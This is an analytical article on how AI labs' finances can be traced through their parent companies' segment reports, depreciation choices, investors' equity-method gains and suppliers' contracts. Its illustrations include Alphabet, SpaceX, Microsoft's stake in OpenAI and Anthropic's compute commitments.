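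Alphabet's chief decision-maker is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. In its filing for the June 2026 quarter, Alphabet (2026) reports three segments: Google Services (Search, YouTube, Android and consumer subscriptions), Google Cloud, and Other Bets (smaller businesses, including driverless cars). Alphabet doesn't use asset figures to evaluate its segments and doesn't publish them by segment, so outsiders can't see how many of its chips each one uses.

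The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes these rules, has recently added two requirements. One, in force since companies' 2024 annual accounts, makes them disclose each segment's significant expenses if the chief decision-maker regularly receives those figures. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* confirms that the company adopted this rule for 2024. Alphabet now reports two cost figures for each segment. For Google Cloud in the June quarter, they were $6.9 billion for employees and $9.0 billion for everything else, from advertising to data centres.

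The second requirement is that companies break down each main cost line in the income statement into items such as staff pay and depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing of equipment. It applies to annual accounts for years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later. Alphabet's first such accounts will cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. They should show how much of its research and development cost is depreciation, which would give outsiders a rough idea of how much computing its researchers use. But the breakdown covers the whole company, so it won't separate AI from other work.

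### Where Google's AI appears

Alphabet's filing and its glossary place the parts of its AI business as follows.

| Activity | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Google AI Pro and AI Ultra, the consumer subscriptions | Google Services, with YouTube subscriptions and phones |
| AI answers in Search | Google Services, with advertising |
| Gemini models sold to businesses | Google Cloud |
| Gemini features in Gmail and Docs for businesses | Google Cloud, with other office software |
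| Renting out AI chips and selling them as complete systems | Google Cloud |
| Developing general AI models | Alphabet-level activities, outside all three segments |

Google doesn't charge for AI answers in Search. Any benefit appears as advertising revenue, and the computing cost is reported only within the total for Google Services. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, cost less than at any time since its launch. He gave no figure, so outsiders can't calculate a margin from his statement.

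Google Cloud's results are easier to find but mix many products. In the September quarter, its revenue was $30.7 billion and its operating margin 36.2%, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. That margin covers ordinary data storage and office software, as well as the chips Google rents to other labs. Google also partly owns some of its cloud customers. Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of future sales includes a $16.8 billion contract with one of them, the joint venture Crux AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

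Google Cloud also doesn't bear the cost of developing the general models it sells. Alphabet records that cost, including researchers' pay and computing, under Alphabet-level activities. This line also includes philanthropy, some legal costs and other central expenses, but Alphabet describes it in the filing as mainly shared AI research. It is the closest thing to a published figure for the cost of developing Gemini.

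The table uses full-year figures from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. The last row subtracts all of the Alphabet-level cost from Google Cloud's profit.

| Operating result, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 121.3 | 139.4 | 80.1 |
| Google Cloud | 6.1 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Other Bets | −4.4 | −7.5 | −3.9 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −10.5 | −16.8 | −11.2 |
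| Whole group | 112.4 | 129.0 | 80.5 |
| Google Cloud after paying for shared AI research | −4.4 | −2.9 | +4.2 |

If Google Cloud had to pay for all the shared research, its 2025 profit of $13.9 billion would become a loss of $2.9 billion. That would charge Cloud too much, because Search uses the models too. If Google Services and Cloud split the research bill in proportion to their revenue, Cloud's share would be about 15%, and its profit would be $11.5 billion. In the first half of 2026, Cloud earned enough to cover the whole bill.

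### How sharing chips can turn a profit into a loss

The same problem arises with data centres. Alphabet runs them centrally and charges its segments for them, generally according to usage, headcount or revenue, but it doesn't disclose which measure it applies to which cost. Moving $1 billion of computing costs from Services to Cloud would have cut Cloud's profit for the June quarter by 11% and raised Services' profit by less than 3%.

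Tarnbrook, an invented group, earns $40 billion a year from advertising and $10 billion from AI. Both divisions use the same chips, which cost $12 billion a year including buildings and electricity. Over a year, the AI division uses 40% of the chip-hours. But its customers work mostly in office hours, and at the busiest time of day the division needs 60% of the chips. The advertising division runs much of its computing at night.

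| $ billion | AI, charged by hours used | AI, charged by peak need | Advertising, charged by hours used | Advertising, charged by peak need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Staff and other costs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Chips | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Operating result | +1.2 | −1.2 | +12.8 | +15.2 |

Charging by hours used is reasonable because each division pays for the computing it receives. Charging by peak need is also reasonable, because Tarnbrook had to buy enough chips for the busiest hour, and the AI division caused most of that demand. The group earns $14 billion under either method, but the AI division makes a profit under one and a loss under the other. If Tarnbrook divided the chip bill in proportion to revenue, the AI division would pay only $2.4 billion and show a profit of $3.6 billion.

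Tarnbrook can't tell from either result what would happen if it closed the AI division. It would save the $4 billion of other costs, but it could save on chips only if it sold them, rented them out or bought fewer in future.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft's segments have long been productivity software, cloud computing and personal computing, and it sells AI through all three. In January 2025 it put the annual revenue run rate of its whole AI business at $13 billion. That figure combines products such as metered access to models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and subscriptions to its Copilot assistants. Microsoft published no matching cost, and an outsider can't work one out from the segments because they include so much besides AI.

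Even a cost figure would be hard to compare with a lab's. Microsoft has built much of its AI business on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI bears most of the cost of developing them. Microsoft's margin therefore depends partly on its contract with OpenAI. Until 2026, OpenAI received 20% of revenue from its models on Azure and Microsoft paid for the computing. Epoch AI reports that since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from these sales. On a $100 sale with $40 of computing costs, Microsoft would have kept $40 under the old terms and would keep $60 under the new ones, although the model and the chips are the same.

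In 2025, Microsoft billed OpenAI for more than OpenAI's revenue, so some of Microsoft's AI income depends on money from OpenAI's backers.

Amazon reports separate results for its North American shops, its international shops and its cloud business, AWS. The AWS results combine ordinary cloud services with AI, including the chips it rents to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found no figure for that arrangement in Amazon's filings, which mention only an "amended commercial arrangement". AWS's profit can show whether the cloud business as a whole is healthy, but not whether its AI chips earn back their cost.

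Meta's accounts separate its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, from Reality Labs, which makes headsets and glasses. Meta earns money from AI mostly by using it to choose posts and advertisements that keep people on its apps. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives outside estimates that, in mid-2025, about half of Meta's chips were used for this work and half for frontier AI. The lab's share has probably grown since, because Meta made frontier AI a higher priority later that year. The two uses also overlap, since the systems that rank posts are large models too. When an advertiser pays more because of better ranking, the payment doesn't show which researchers' work improved it, so even Meta may not know what its lab earns.

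### SpaceX's separate AI segment

SpaceX reports AI separately from rockets and from Connectivity, which is mostly the Starlink internet service. Tunguz took these 2025 figures from its prospectus.

| SpaceX in 2025, $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 11.4 | +4.4 | 4.2 |
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |

Satellite Today's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports revenue of $18.7 billion and an operating loss of $2.6 billion, which match the sums of the segment figures apart from rounding. The AI segment's operating loss was about twice its revenue. Without that segment, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of nearly $4 billion.

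Starlink could have paid for only a small part of SpaceX's AI segment in 2025, although Tunguz writes that it funds the enterprise. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the AI segment's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, at −$14 billion that year. It puts Starlink's profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at 63% of revenue, or about $7.2 billion. After its own capital spending, Starlink had about $3 billion left, enough to cover roughly a fifth of the AI segment's shortfall. Investors and lenders must have covered most of the rest.

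The gap was wider in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, more than twice Starlink's revenue of $3.25 billion.

The segment's operating result was very different by the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports AI revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $2.56 billion in the second quarter. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which Connectivity contributed $2.37 billion. The other two segments therefore made a combined operating profit of about $0.4 billion, assuming that SpaceX left no large costs outside its segments. If Space was still making a loss, AI must have made more than that.

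This doesn't mean Grok pays for itself, because the AI segment also includes the social network X and the computing that SpaceX rents to other companies. Anthropic apparently paid $5.03 billion in rent, about two thirds of the segment's revenue. If SpaceX kept half of the rent after costs, the rest of the segment lost about $2 billion. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) notes that the filing didn't identify customers' industries or give the revenue from outside the technology sector.

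A separate segment helps readers judge a lab's finances only if the lab makes up most of that segment. According to Morningstar, advertising on X brought in more than half of the AI segment's revenue in 2025. In 2026, rent from a rival lab replaced advertising as the main source.

The rent may also be insecure. SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic runs to May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors found that either side could end it with 90 days' notice. The AI segment's capital spending reached $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. SpaceX expects group capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about double the group's third-quarter figure, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026).

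### How many years a chip should last

The number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its chips can decide whether its AI business shows a profit.

Suppose Tarnbrook buys $30 billion of chips, which then bring in $8 billion a year after every cost except depreciation.

| Years of use assumed | Depreciation each year, $ billion | Result each year, $ billion | Value left in the accounts after three years, $ billion |
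|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +2 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | +3 | 15 |

Tarnbrook's cash is the same in all three cases. If the chips are useless after three years, it has lost $6 billion on them whichever period it chose. With the three-year period, it reports $2 billion of that loss each year. With the six-year period, it reports $9 billion of profit over three years and then writes off $15 billion at once. If the chips last six years, the three-year period understates profit in the first three years and overstates it in the next three.

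In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years, and Burry estimated that these companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. New chips do reduce what an old one can earn, because they serve each token far more cheaply. The owner of a working H100 will switch it off if its rental income no longer covers its electricity and space.

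So far, the rental market hasn't supported a life as short as three years. The hourly rental price of an H100 fell by 58% between late 2023 and the end of 2025. Over about the same time, a company would have written off a little over a third of the chip's cost using a six-year life, or nearly three quarters using a three-year life. Rents then recovered, and Nvidia reported lease renewals at up to twice the original price. But these prices reflect a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, the older chips will probably lose value first.

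The companies disagree about how long a server's useful life is. Microsoft lengthened its estimate from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet moved to six years in January 2023. In January 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its expected depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion. Anyone comparing two companies' cloud or AI profits should first put their depreciation on the same basis.

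Alphabet's choice of asset lives doesn't yet determine whether the group is profitable. In the first half of 2026, its depreciation was $13.6 billion. Halving every asset's life would at most have doubled that, which would have cut operating profit by 17%, from $80.5 billion to $66.9 billion. Even if Google Cloud had borne the entire increase, it would still have made a profit of $1.8 billion before paying for shared AI research.

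The effect will grow, though. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on equipment and buildings in those six months, six times its depreciation, and it starts depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use. If $120 billion of the $200 billion in capital spending it plans for 2026 goes on servers, depreciating them over six years will add $20 billion a year to its costs. Depreciating them over three years will add $40 billion a year.

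### Setting limits on Google's AI result

An outsider can't calculate Google's profit from AI but can estimate how low it might be, starting with the cost of AI in Search.

In the June quarter, Google Services had $42.7 billion of costs other than employees. It paid $16.2 billion of this to partners that send Google traffic or show its advertisements. The remaining $26.5 billion, up from $23.5 billion a year earlier, included videos for YouTube, legal charges and data centres. AI in Search therefore can't have added more than about $3.1 billion to the quarter's costs, unless some other cost fell. Search revenue rose by $9.1 billion over the same year, although AI answers may have caused only part of the increase.

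Google Cloud made $8.8 billion in that quarter, and Alphabet-level activities cost $5.8 billion. If Cloud had paid for those activities and the whole $3.1 billion in Search, it would have almost exactly broken even.

This test is harsh on AI because it credits AI with none of the extra Search revenue. It is also generous, because it counts the profit on ordinary cloud services and office software as if AI had earned it, and leaves out what AI in Search already cost a year earlier. Some of the engineers who build AI into particular products also work inside the segments. Google's AI may therefore be making an operating loss, but the loss would have to come from costs already in the segments, not from the increases outsiders can see.

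Chip counts give a rough check on the lab's own costs. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. It estimates that Google had about 4 million in operation at the end of 2025 and that slightly under half served DeepMind and its models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million in 1.9 gigawatts of data centres. At Dylan Patel's figure of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, OpenAI's capacity would cost $19 billion to $29 billion a year. If DeepMind used 1.9 million equivalents at the same price per equivalent, it would cost $21 billion to $32 billion a year.

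That range covers both developing models and serving them. Alphabet-level activities, which cost $16.8 billion in 2025, include developers' pay but not the cost of serving customers, so the two figures are compatible. Google's cost is probably lower than the range, because it owns most of its chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. The estimate of DeepMind's share is also tentative, because Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to Cloud, which includes both rival labs renting chips and businesses using Gemini.

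### How much a parent can pay

A lab funded by its parent doesn't have to pay interest, give up shares or publish a prospectus to get the money. The whole group's shareholders bear the cost. The parent can also find another use for the lab's chips, so buying too many is less risky.

This is an advantage for the group, but not always for the lab, because a parent that needs money can quickly decide to rent its lab's chips to a competitor. xAI had the equivalent of about 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. In 2026 the group agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 of them, along with part of a second one. Epoch AI notes that the group was also planning a large expansion of the second site, so xAI may get the capacity back.

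The cash left across the whole group limits how much it can support its lab. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's operating profit for the September quarter at $40.6 billion. Yet its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, because it spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings. Its operations must have brought in about $42.3 billion, enough to pay for 82% of that spending. The analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, said that Alphabet was funding its AI expansion "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash", but that was true of less than a fifth of the quarter's capital spending.

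Gerut also reports that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026. Alphabet's filing shows that it had received $49.6 billion by the end of that month. It had also arranged to sell up to $40 billion more in shares over time, mainly to pay tax on employees' shares, but hadn't sold any of them yet. The $84.8 billion probably includes these planned sales.

Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise to $300 billion in 2027. If its operations kept generating cash at the September quarter's rate, they would bring in about $169 billion, leaving a gap of $131 billion. Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover a gap of that size for less than two years. If cash from operations grew by a third, as it did in the first half of 2026, the gap would be about $75 billion and the money would last more than three years.

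Alphabet could have negative free cash flow even if its AI work were profitable, because it buys equipment that should bring in revenue for several years, and much of that equipment serves Cloud customers. Negative free cash flow shows how heavily Alphabet is relying on that future revenue. If the revenue falls short, the group can stop buying chips, but it will find it much harder to recover the money it has already spent.

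Two parent companies with labs of similar size can offer them very different financial security. Alphabet's other businesses make enough money to support DeepMind for a long time if capital spending slows. At SpaceX, the AI segment's capital spending in the third quarter was about seven times the Connectivity segment's operating profit, so xAI's prospects depend much more on lenders, investors and rent from other labs than DeepMind's do.

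### Why companies don't publish more

Companies can defend not reporting an AI profit figure by arguing that AI is part of everything they sell. Alphabet says it manages its data centres centrally because of "the integrated nature of Alphabet". A researcher may improve a model that then answers questions in Search, writes emails in Gmail and runs a customer's software, and no rule determines how much of that researcher's pay belongs to each product. Tarnbrook's accounts show how misleading a single figure could be.

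Disclosure could also help competitors and large customers. If rivals knew Google's margin on Gemini, they would know how far Google could cut prices before losing money. Large customers would know how hard they could bargain.

Critics can reply that companies already have much of the information. Alphabet charges its segments for computing according to usage, so it must already measure that usage. SpaceX publishes revenue and capital spending for its AI segment and still competes for customers. Critics can also answer the argument about competitors with Strauss and O'Reilly's comparison to oil producers, which have to report their figures even if rivals find them useful.

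Companies also have considerable freedom to decide what investors need to know. The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that the company makes that judgement first. Regulators can question it. When SpaceX was preparing to list its shares, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it had considered filing its contract with Anthropic. Regulators can raise such questions more easily about a contract than about the cost of an AI answer in Search, which appears in no document that outsiders can request.

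The companies have the better argument against publishing a single AI profit figure, because it would depend heavily on how they allocated shared costs. They have a much weaker case against publishing how they divide computing between outside customers, their own products and the development of new models. Those figures would involve fewer accounting choices, and outsiders could apply their own prices to them. Google has already disclosed Cloud's share and could publish how the rest is split between Search, advertising and DeepMind without revealing any product's margin.

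## Recovering a lab's figures from its investors' and suppliers' filings

A private lab doesn't have to publish its accounts, but many of its investors and suppliers have to publish theirs. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors searched the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database for the company's name and counted 999 filings between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them written by Anthropic. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, but a few gave the price of a contract or the size of a gain.

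### Dividing an investor's share of the loss

A company that owns a large part of another business without controlling it normally uses the equity method and books its share of that business's profit or loss. If an investor with 30% of Larkfield, the invented lab, books a loss of $4.5 billion, Larkfield's net loss must be about $15 billion.

Microsoft, which had a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, reported that the investment reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. Several articles, including Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, divided $3.1 billion by 27% to estimate OpenAI's total loss for the quarter at about $11.5 billion.

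Both figures need correcting. The $3.1 billion is the loss after Microsoft's own tax saving, which doesn't affect OpenAI's loss. The loss before tax was $4.1 billion, according to an analyst's question on the earnings call, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. The 27% stake dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, after the quarter ended. Longport's *Microsoft's financial report leaked OpenAI's financial data* puts the earlier stake at 32.5%.

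| Implied OpenAI loss, $ billion | 27% stake | 32.5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| From the $3.1 billion after tax | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| From the $4.1 billion before tax | 15.2 | 12.6 |

The best estimate is $12.6 billion. The two corrections partly cancel out, so the cruder $11.5 billion was not far off.

The timing of the loss is less certain. Microsoft can record an equity-method result up to three months late if it doesn't get the figures in time, so the loss may have occurred in April–June.

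The $12.6 billion is also a net loss, although Longport took it as a sign of how fast OpenAI was burning cash. The Information reported that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts show a net loss of $18.8 billion for the year before revaluations, an average of $4.7 billion a quarter. A quarterly loss of $12.6 billion therefore probably includes a large revaluation of investors' conversion rights. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the increase came entirely from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, so the explanation should be in OpenAI's accounts rather than elsewhere in Microsoft's.

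OpenAI's 2024 results allow a rough test of this method. Microsoft lost about $1.9 billion on OpenAI between July and December 2024, according to its quarterly figures. It lost $1.5 billion in the 12 months before that, some of it in 2023. Its loss for calendar 2024 was therefore between $1.9 billion and $3.4 billion, which implies that OpenAI lost $5.9 billion to $10.5 billion if Microsoft's stake was already 32.5%. The audited loss for the whole OpenAI group, $8.84 billion, falls within that range.

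### What changed after OpenAI's restructuring

The same calculation now gives absurd answers. The table shows how OpenAI affected Microsoft's net income before and after the restructuring.

| Quarter | Effect on Microsoft's net income, $ billion |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | −3.1 |
| October–December 2025 | +7.6 |
| January–March 2026 | about −0.02 |
| April–June 2026 | about +0.5 |
| July–September 2026 | +0.2 |

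Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Microsoft had a $19 million loss on its OpenAI stake in the March quarter. Dividing that loss by Microsoft's percentage stake gives an OpenAI loss of about $70 million. Yet *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion that quarter and an operating margin of −122%, which means an operating loss of about $7 billion.

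Microsoft books a gain when OpenAI sells shares to others at a high price. Suppose an investor owns 30% of a lab with net assets of $10 billion, a share worth $3 billion on its books. The lab then sells new shares for $40 billion, and the investor's stake falls to 27%. Its share of the lab's $50 billion is now $13.5 billion, so it books a "dilution gain" of $10.5 billion, although the lab has earned nothing. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft attributes most of its $6.5 billion net gain on OpenAI to a dilution gain from the restructuring.

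Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each period, it works out how much it would receive if OpenAI closed and shared out its net assets at their value in the accounts, and it books the change in that amount. It uses this method instead of multiplying OpenAI's loss by its stake, which was about 25% by June 2026, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share.

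Suppose an investor owns 25% of a lab and can take either the first $4 billion in a liquidation or a quarter of the total, whichever is more.

| | Lab's net assets, $ billion | Investor would receive, $ billion | Lab's loss, $ billion | Investor's loss, $ billion | Loss implied by a 25% stake, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | | | |
| After year 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After year 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

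An outsider can't reverse this calculation without knowing the investor's rights. If Microsoft already used this method in the September 2025 quarter, the $12.6 billion estimate would be unreliable too. The passage that Windows Central quotes from that quarter's report mentions only "our share of OpenAI’s income or loss".

The simple method would probably have stopped working soon anyway. An investor normally stops booking losses once its investment's book value reaches zero, unless it has promised to put in more money. Microsoft valued its equity-method investments at a total of $6.0 billion in June 2025, and it booked a $4.1 billion loss on OpenAI in the next quarter.

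### Gains that come from a higher share price

A company can record its shares in a private business at cost and revalue them only when similar shares sell at a different price. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon raised the value of its private holdings by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, "primarily from our nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic". The gain almost certainly came from Anthropic's February funding round, in which investors paid much more per share than in September 2025. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the same quarter.

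Such a gain doesn't measure the lab's earnings, but it can give a rough idea of how much of the lab the investor owns. The February investors valued Anthropic at about $351 billion before adding their own money, 92% more than in September. If Amazon had last valued its shares at the September price, a gain of $12.3 billion implies that their value rose from about $13.4 billion before the round to $25.7 billion after it, which is about 7% of Anthropic.

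Fortune later estimated Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion, which implies that Amazon owns 14% to 17% of Anthropic. The calculated share is probably too low because Amazon still held much of its investment as convertible notes, which it valued separately. Gains on those notes may also explain why Fortune reported a larger total gain on Anthropic for Amazon that quarter, $16.8 billion.

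Revaluation gains can make an investor's own business appear to grow faster than it does. Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the June quarter. Its adjusted net income rose 22% to $35.3 billion, a figure that excludes the effect of OpenAI but includes the Anthropic gain. Without that gain, adjusted net income would have grown about 13%, assuming Microsoft's usual tax rate of about 20% applied. These gains are reported below operating profit, so operating profit is the better measure of the investor's own business. If a later funding round prices the lab's shares lower, the investor could record a loss instead.

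When a lab's convertible notes rise in value, the investor records a gain and the lab records a charge, provided the lab counts the notes as a liability. A lab normally records nothing when the price of its ordinary shares rises, so Cape Fear Advisors' statement that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge" doesn't normally apply to those shares. Cape Fear Advisors correctly expected a large revaluation charge in Anthropic's accounts, but nobody could have calculated it from Amazon's gain.

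### What suppliers' contracts reveal

SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus a three-year contract under which Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month, with a 90-day exit. The payments would total $45 billion over the full term, but because of the exit, Anthropic was committed at any time to only about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion.

SpaceX can also exit the agreement, which is a risk for Anthropic. PitchBook estimated that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

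To calculate a price per megawatt, an outsider has to know how much capacity the contract covers. Smalera says it covers one site, Colossus 1, with 300 megawatts. That would put the price at $50 million per megawatt a year, more than three times the top of Dylan Patel's range for the cost of computing. Cape Fear Advisors interprets the prospectus to mean that the fee covers capacity at two sites, which would explain at least some of the difference.

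Anthropic's largest contracts were harder to find than its lease from TeraWulf. A supplier has to disclose what matters to its own investors, so a large company may not separately report a deal that would transform a small one. TeraWulf filed details of the lease, which covers about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years. Google's much larger contract with Anthropic appears only within Google's cloud backlog, without Anthropic's name.

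Press releases can fill some of the gaps in filings. Broadcom's filing on the chip financing refers to "a customer", but its press release names Anthropic. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced an Anthropic deal reported to be worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings.

The best figures for OpenAI now come from Microsoft, which must disclose its dealings with OpenAI as a related party. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, an average of $6.0 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than the $5.7 billion that customers reportedly paid OpenAI in the March quarter, and Microsoft is only one of OpenAI's suppliers.

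OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to the accounts Zitron published, and $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months' worth of bills. Microsoft was therefore giving OpenAI more short-term credit as OpenAI's bills grew. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted article, puts OpenAI's payments at $10 billion for July to September 2026. If that is right, OpenAI is spending at a rate of $40 billion a year with Microsoft.

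### Estimating revenue from a revenue share

If a lab pays a partner a fixed share of its revenue, an outsider can calculate that revenue by dividing the payment by the rate. For example, if a partner receives 20% of Larkfield's revenue and reports $2 billion from it, Larkfield's revenue is $10 billion.

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, but the leaked accounts don't list this payment separately. They show that Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, of which OpenAI booked $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. The revenue share is most likely included in that $6.05 billion, along with the cost of serving users. Dividing all of it by 20% would give revenue of about $30 billion, more than twice the audited $13.07 billion.

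20% of OpenAI's actual revenue is $2.6 billion, which is 43% of that $6.05 billion. An outsider who guessed 53% instead of 43% would have overestimated OpenAI's revenue by about $3 billion. Microsoft's $24.1 billion is no easier to use, because it also combines the revenue share with ordinary sales.

Payments in the other direction can also distort the estimate. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If a filing gave only a $2.6 billion revenue share net of that payment, the estimate of OpenAI's revenue would be $11.6 billion, about 12% too low.

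The method will also become less useful. According to Sacra, Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated their revenue share to cap the total and end payments in 2030. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, its payments will stop even if its revenue keeps growing.

### How outside estimates compared with the accounts

Smalera and PitchBook both tried to work out Anthropic's finances in June 2026, four months before its prospectus appeared. They used suppliers' filings, company announcements and leaked investor documents. The table compares their figures with those Anthropic later published.

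| Anthropic | Estimate in June 2026 | Later disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar of revenue, first quarter | $0.71 | $0.72 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue, second quarter | $0.56 | $0.48 |
| Staff pay in shares, per quarter | $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion | about $1.0 billion in the third quarter |
| Revenue in 2026 | $35 billion to $44 billion | $33.2 billion by September |
| Net revenue retention | 140% | about 900% |
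| Computing commitments | about $176 billion | $630 billion |

The compute ratios were fairly accurate. But PitchBook subtracted them from each dollar of revenue and called the results gross margins, even though most of the compute was for research and development.

Part of the second quarter's improvement lasted into the third quarter, the first at SpaceX's full price. PitchBook was right to name that quarter as the test of whether the improvement would last.

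PitchBook's range for Anthropic's 2026 revenue is almost certainly too low. For the year's total to stay within it, quarterly revenue would have to fall from $17 billion in the third quarter to less than $11 billion in the fourth.

The retention estimate was the furthest off. PitchBook called 140% conservative and gave 170% as its upper limit. Anthropic's run rate had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. At 140% retention, the customers it had at the start of the year would have provided only $1.4 billion of that $9 billion, and new customers the other $7.6 billion. That was possible, but 170% should have looked doubtful as an upper limit.

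PitchBook also described the $126.8 billion Anthropic had raised as already "deployed", although the company's October filing showed that most of its funding was unspent.

The $176 billion of commitments is the sum of three contracts that Smalera listed, which are with SpaceX, Amazon and the company leasing Google's chips. It is 28% of the total Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic signed some of the other agreements after June, but a list of known contracts can only give a minimum for the total.

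The record for OpenAI is also mixed. Microsoft's 2025 annual report included $4.7 billion of "other" expenses without saying how much came from OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. Attributing the whole amount to OpenAI would have been nearly right, because Microsoft later put its OpenAI losses for that year at $4.8 billion.

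The $11.5 billion quarterly loss was much more misleading. Multiplying it by four gives $46 billion a year, which is more than twice OpenAI's audited operating loss for 2025 but well below its net loss of $60.35 billion.

The Information's report of $2.5 billion of cash burn in six months gave a better idea of OpenAI's cash needs and is easier to reconcile with the full-year loss of about $8 billion that the *Financial Times* reported. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) explains that the $8 billion figure leaves out staff pay in shares, computing credits from Microsoft and the revaluation. Because of the credits, OpenAI didn't pay all of Microsoft's charges in cash, so a supplier's revenue from a lab can overstate the lab's cash spending.

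## Comparing commitments with cash and testing bad cases

Dividing a lab's cash by its latest burn gives a quick estimate of its runway. But that estimate is too long when contracts the lab has already signed are about to raise its payments, as at Larkfield.

OpenAI shows how large the error can be. It had about $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, and investors agreed to provide another $122 billion in March 2026. It reportedly burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the combined $162 billion would last almost 11 years. But in early 2026 OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion that year, $57 billion in 2027 and $85 billion in 2028, which would use up the $162 billion in December 2028.

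The quick method can't estimate Anthropic's runway, because the company's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. That makes its runway look endless, but Anthropic has signed contracts for $900.9 billion, most of them for computing it has not yet received.

A better method is to list the payments by date, separate those the lab could cancel, and calculate how much revenue it would need from customers to cover the rest.

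### Anthropic's payments by date

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of undrawn credit. Apart from rounding, these add up to the $146.6 billion of liquidity that Nolan reports. In November, Anthropic received another $117.6 billion, before fees, from its listing and the private sale to partners. The liquidity and the new money total $264.2 billion.

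Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion on November 2 and at $900.9 billion eight days later. The table uses the later figures, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The yearly averages are calculated from them.

| Period | Commitments, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027–December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
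| 2031–2045 | 449.3 | 30 |
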